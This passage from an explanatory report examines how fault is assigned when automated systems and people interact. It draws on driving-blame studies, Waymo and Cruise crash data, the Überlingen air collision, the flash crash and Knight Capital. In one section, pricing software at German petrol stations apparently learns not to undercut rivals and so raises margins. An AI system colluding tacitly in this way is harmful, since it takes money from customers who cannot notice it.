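| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
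| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

People blamed the machine less than the person when the two shared a car, whichever was the main driver. When only the backup made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian, a machine received a blame rating of 84 and a person 87, so people were not simply more lenient toward machines. They also rated the two as equally competent, so they did not expect less of the machine.

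The second study compared cars in which a human and a machine shared control with one that a machine drove alone. The car or its manufacturer received a blame rating of 76 when the machine drove alone, but 60 when a human backup was present and failed to act. A company might therefore attract less blame by adding a human supervisor, even one who prevents nothing, which is an example of the moral crumple zone.

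The gap between person and machine was about 17 points in the first two studies, 11 in the fourth, which presented the crash as a newspaper article, and less than 3 in the fifth, which used similar articles and a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and Levine fear that juries will excuse carmakers and leave them with too little reason to improve their designs, so they suggest that federal safety standards may be necessary. The direction of the effect was the same across the studies, which gives their concern some support. But a 3-point difference would seldom matter in court unless the victim's share of fault was already close to the level that bars recovery.

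Evidence that a supervisor could not have coped may not reduce the blame they receive much. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, 250 people read about a car that suddenly asked its driver to take over shortly before a crash. They rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's, but gave the distracted driver about 10 points more responsibility. It made no significant difference whether the driver had chosen to use the entertainment system or had started daydreaming. The car and its manufacturer each received over 50 points less than the driver.

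A jury might react the same way to an employee who had two minutes for each order. It could accept that the employee had little chance of noticing the pack size and still assign them a large share of the fault for approving the order. But unlike a daydreaming driver, an employer that sets an impossible workload has made a choice, and none of these studies included such an employer.

### When the machine drives alone

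*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found the opposite tendency. Overall, participants blamed machines more than human drivers for the same mistakes. The paper reports two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, about crashes in which a car had only one driver. Some participants read only about human drivers and others only about machines.

In the second study, the average rating for both kinds of driver also varied with the difficulty of the situation, from 73 out of 100 in simple situations to 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants blamed the machines more in novel situations, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. Franklin and colleagues had expected people to make more allowance for machines in these situations because machines cope badly with them.

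Participants considered mistakes more likely when a machine was driving, so a belief that machines are better drivers does not explain how they assigned blame. They may hold machines to a higher standard, but Franklin and colleagues could not confirm this.

Differences in study design explain much of the apparent conflict with the findings on shared-control cars. Awad and Levine's participants compared a person and a machine that had both failed in the same crash, so they could shift blame from one to the other. Franklin and colleagues' participants had only one driver to judge. In Carro and Lagnado's study, participants blamed the AI more than its user when the user had asked only for money, but in that case only the AI had chosen to commit a crime.

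Design does not explain everything. Awad and Levine's second study also included cars with a single driver, and human and machine drivers both received a blame score of 76 for failing to steer away. Whether people blame a lone machine more than a lone human may therefore depend on the kind of mistake.

### From an online survey to a jury

All of these experiments used short stories with settled facts. At a trial, the buyer and the seller would argue about what the approval screen had shown and whether the check would have worked. Jurors would hear witnesses and expert evidence over several days, and the judge would instruct them on the law.

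Jurors would also have to discuss the case with one another, whereas the participants answered alone, so the experiments can't be used to predict how discussion would change jurors' judgments. Discussion might correct a juror who had overlooked the software's developer, or let one confident juror persuade the others that the employee should have read the order.

Most of the samples came from paid survey websites. Nguyen and colleagues accepted only people with a bachelor's degree and trained them on the legal tests for fault, so their participants were probably more careful than an average jury. Their task was also closer to a real verdict than the others, because the percentages participants assigned had to add up to 100. In the other studies, participants rated each party separately, so a rating of 50 does not mean that the party should pay half the loss.

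No experiment has tested how people assign blame when a supervised agent deals with an autonomous one. Existing results support different answers for the order of 1,000 packs. The buyer's employee resembles a backup driver who missed a machine's mistake, and people tend to blame that driver more than the machine. The seller's agent resembles a driverless car, for which people blame the company heavily. A jury might put well over 40% of the fault on the buyer if it focused on the approval, or most of the fault on the seller if it focused on the unattended sales agent.

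## What do road traffic, aviation and financial markets show?

Automated systems have operated on roads, in the air and on stock exchanges for years. When something went wrong, courts, insurers and regulators had to decide who paid, and far more was at stake than in an online survey.

### Who hits whom on the road

In 2021 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, issued its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires companies that run automated cars to report their crashes but not how far the cars drive. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage voluntarily, so it is the main company whose crash rate outsiders can calculate.

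*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares the crash rates of driverless Waymo cars and human drivers. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. It reviewed reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22% that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

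| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with people's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| The car runs into the back of another | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Another vehicle runs into the back of the car | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| One vehicle hits another's side or meets it at an angle | 23 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
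| Sideswipe | 9 | 77% lower | 55% to 88% lower |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 85% lower | 60% to 94% lower |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) reports a similar pattern in data from all companies, with the automated car in front in 97% of 446 rear-end crashes. American courts commonly presume that the driver behind was careless, so a long-standing rule already settles many of these disputes.

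By Waymo's own more recent count, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than expected of average human drivers over the same distance. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% lower (15 instead of an expected 404). Rear-end crashes fell least in percentage terms, by 48% (88 instead of 169). Waymo had also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections in an earlier paper, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, which covered 56.7 million miles.

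These comparisons have limits. The study by Teoh and colleagues is a preprint about one company and leaves out motorways. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes it covers were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the comparison describes traffic fairly but is less useful for deciding what a careful driver would have done.

The models of driver care suggested that people might drive less carefully around safer cars. The crash data show no sign of this, since other drivers did not run into Waymo cars more often than into each other. But this is a weak test, because a car that brakes smoothly gets hit less often even if the drivers behind it pay less attention.

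Being struck does not make a party blameless. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) quotes a report in which a driverless car stopped at the kerb and its passenger opened a door into the path of a passing SUV. The SUV hit the door, but few people would blame only the SUV's driver.

The companies write these reports, and their wording can affect who seems responsible. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model work out from each company's description which vehicle had hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model reached the same conclusion in only 7 of them. A court that relied on one company's account of what its agent did could make the same mistake.

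Knowing who was in control at the moment of impact can also mislead. In Wiacek's figures for rear-end crashes and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car struck the other vehicle in 14 of 504 crashes with no safety driver, and in 14 of 45 where a safety driver had deliberately taken over. Safety drivers probably take over mostly when a crash is already likely, so this difference does not show that they made things worse. For the same reason, a record that a person had control last, such as an employee's approval, is weak evidence of who created the danger.

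### Who paid for the crashes

Insurance claims are a better guide than crash reports to who bore the loss. In a 2024 study, researchers at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those against human drivers. Property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower for the driverless cars.

A company can still bear a loss that someone else caused, because a right to compensation is worth little if nobody can identify the person responsible. According to Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026), the other driver fled in 43 of 88 police-reported crashes, although Waymo disputes that its cars are more prone to hit-and-runs.

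Because of the same problem, one company paid for a much more serious crash. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The human driver fled. Cruise settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports.

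Cruise had also omitted the dragging from its first reports to NHTSA, which fined the company $1.5 million and required it to report more fully. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business. The settlement does not show how a jury would have divided the fault, but the victim was able to identify a responsible company that had the money to pay.

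### A driverless car and a supervised robot

On 27 December 2024, a Waymo car hit a Serve Robotics sidewalk delivery robot in West Hollywood. The car was driving itself with nobody inside, while a remote supervisor was controlling the robot, as Serve then required whenever one crossed an intersection. According to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), the robot reached the kerb, backed up to correct its position and moved towards the ramp as the car turned right. The car braked hard but still hit the robot at 4 miles per hour.

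Waymo said that its software correctly recognised the robot as an inanimate object, and that the car is more cautious around pedestrians. A Waymo filing in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* very probably describes the same collision, although it omits the day and the robot's owner. In Waymo's account, the car had a green light and the robot was crossing against a red hand signal. The filing also reports damage to both machines, but TechCrunch reported none.

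Neither company would tell TechCrunch how they would divide liability if such a collision did more harm, though they said they were working together to avoid similar collisions. If Waymo's account is right, the machine with a person in control broke the traffic rule, so supervision alone would be a poor reason to favour Serve. But Waymo wrote that account, and a jury could still ask whether the car should have waited for a robot it had already detected. By contrast, Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes in 2023, each between two Cruise cars, so there was no other company for Cruise to sue.

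### Überlingen: two instructions and no agreed priority

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard, many of them schoolchildren, according to the German air-accident agency's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004). Both planes carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). When two planes get too close, their systems exchange signals so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend.

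The Swiss company Skyguide controlled the airspace. One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and he noticed the danger late.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly, and its crew begins to do so |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend; the 757's crew obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev keeps descending |
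| 13 | The 757's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not take it in |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The planes collide at 34,890 feet |

On the cockpit recording, one member of the Tupolev's crew points out that TCAS "says climb", and another answers that the controller is guiding them down. The aviation journalist Learmount notes that the controller's repeated instruction may have confirmed their decision to descend. The planes would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller, or if both had followed TCAS. The controller had not told the 757 to descend, so it would have stayed above the Tupolev, and the two TCAS instructions were designed to work together.

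The BFU blamed the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction. It also examined why both had happened. According to Aviation Safety Network, it found that international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that Skyguide's management had for years tolerated having only one controller at work on quiet nights. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes Skyguide as the most widely criticised party.

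The danger was already known from January 2001, when two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Japan asked for action, but the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had not changed its rules by the time of the German crash.

No single court divided the responsibility:

- Skyguide, Switzerland and Germany set up a fund that compensated many of the families.
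- In 2006, a court in Konstanz held Germany liable to the Russian airline, because Germany had handed control of its airspace to a foreign company without a valid legal basis. Germany appealed, and the two sides settled in 2013 before a final ruling.
- In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees.
- Some families sued the American makers of the TCAS equipment in Spain. They won, and Spain's Supreme Court upheld the result in 2015.

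The controller never stood trial, because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed him in 2004. A court convicted the managers who had accepted the single-controller shifts, so legal responsibility extended beyond the person who gave the last instruction. But the cases took more than twelve years and ended without establishing what percentage of responsibility the controller, the crew, the employer and the manufacturers each bore.

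The safety rule came much faster. In November 2003, ICAO made clear that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the plane's flight path until the conflict is over. A later version of the TCAS software reduced the harm if someone still broke the rule, because it was better at reversing its instructions when one of the planes didn't follow them. Europe required this version on most airliners by December 2015.

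### The flash crash and the trades that exchanges cancelled

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies was briefly down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, before it regained most of the loss. In a joint report that September, the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the fall to a nervous market and one very large automated sale. A mutual fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

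Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one stretch of 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The reselling raised the volume, which led the fund's program to sell faster. An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange then gave buyers time to return. Each program largely did what its owner had set it to do. Prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that day. He pleaded guilty, but researchers disagree about how much he contributed.

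The disorder spread to individual shares, some of which traded for a cent and others for $100,000. That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade priced at least 60% above or below the share's price at 2:40 p.m., shortly before the worst of the fall. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades. If a share was priced at $40 at 2:40 p.m., someone who then sold it for $15 got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 bore the loss.

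Traders told the regulators that they did not know how the exchanges had arrived at 60%. They also said that uncertainty about cancellations made them less willing to trade. A firm that buys a share at a very low price and sells it again can lose heavily if the exchange cancels only the purchase. In September 2010, the SEC therefore approved fixed thresholds for normal trading hours:

| Shares affected | Distance from the reference price at which an exchange can cancel |
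|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 companies, price up to $25 | 10% |
| Fewer than 5 companies, price from $25 to $50 | 5% |
| Fewer than 5 companies, price above $50 | 3% |
| 5 to 19 companies | 10% |
| 20 or more companies | 30% |

A trading firm generally had to ask for a review of a trade within 30 minutes. From 2013, the exchanges also introduced price bands, which prevent most of the trades that would need a review.

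### Knight Capital

An expensive software failure soon tested the new thresholds. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that carried out share orders for retail brokers, started using new software that a technician had installed on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new software switched on an old program that did not register when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

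In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. It lost over $460 million. According to the SEC's order, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Employees then worsened the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

The trades involved shares of more than 20 companies, so the 30% threshold applied, and the exchange cancelled trades in only six of them. Knight reportedly asked the head of the SEC, Mary Schapiro, to allow more cancellations, and she refused. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million, and it merged with a rival the following year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate controls on the orders it sent, in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to have such controls.

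The result was harsh, but it put the loss on the firm that could most easily have prevented it, by checking one server or capping its orders. It also protected counterparties that had traded at ordinary prices and had no reason to suspect a mistake. Nobody had to determine what a programmer knew, whereas the Singapore court had to do so in the *Quoine* case.

### When both petrol stations use software

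Harm can also arise when nothing malfunctions. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) studies this using price records from German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers inferred this from sudden shifts in how stations behaved, such as more frequent price changes and quicker responses to rivals.

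A station that adopts software may differ from others in ways that also affect its profits. To deal with this, the researchers used how widely each station's brand had adopted the software elsewhere, which should depend less on local conditions. They then compared markets with different numbers of competitors:

- A station with no nearby competitor earned no higher margin after adopting the software.
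- Where two stations competed and only one adopted, average margins did not rise.
- Where both adopted, margins rose by 28%, according to the 2020 version of the study.

The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not see the software or confirm who used it.

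A 28% increase in a margin of 8 cents a litre adds a little over €1 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank. Motorists paid this, and hardly any could have noticed it. Competition law bans agreements to keep prices high, but two stations that separately buy software have not necessarily agreed on anything. Comparative fault would not help either, since each station could say that it had only set its own prices. The finding did not lead to any specific rule.

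Customers did better in mixed markets, where a person set prices on one side, than in markets where software set them on both. This is a reason not to assume that the person is always the weak point when people and software interact, although a slower human competitor may have protected motorists unintentionally.

### What would transfer to a marketplace for agents

Right of way, the TCAS rule and the cancellation thresholds all set in advance what would happen when two sides disagreed, without anyone having to measure blame first. A marketplace for AI agents could have a similar rule that stops an order whenever an automatic check and an employee's approval conflict. Stopping is easier here than in aviation because most orders for components can wait an hour, while a plane cannot stop in the air.

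TCAS's priority over controllers is a poor reason to let AI agents overrule people in general. TCAS does one narrow job, and the BFU, quoted by FlightGlobal, describes it as "a last line of defence". It uses signals from both planes and leaves only seconds to act. A purchasing agent with a faulty catalogue has none of these reasons to overrule an employee who knows how many components the firm needs.

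Under the exchange thresholds, the order for 1,000 packs would stand, because the thresholds depend on price and the buyer paid the normal price for each pack. Its mistake, like most of Knight's, was about quantity. A marketplace would need a test based on quantity. It might let either side cancel within 30 minutes if an order were more than five times the customer's largest previous one. New customers would have no previous orders to compare. A buyer might also use the rule to escape a bargain it regretted, so the marketplace would have to keep the period short or charge for cancelling.

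Exchanges can enforce such rules because every trader has joined the exchange and accepted them, and because a price from moments earlier can serve as a reference. Two agents that find each other through an open directory have no shared authority to enforce rules between them. Some deals between such agents, like the sponsorship at Davos, also have no obvious reference price.

Road users and pilots also share an interest in avoiding collisions, whereas a seller may profit when a buyer orders too much. A priority rule that works between pilots could therefore invite manipulation between traders, for instance if a seller learned how to trigger the buyer's automatic approval. A collision is also obvious at once, while an agent that pays slightly too much on every order may, like the German motorists, continue for years.
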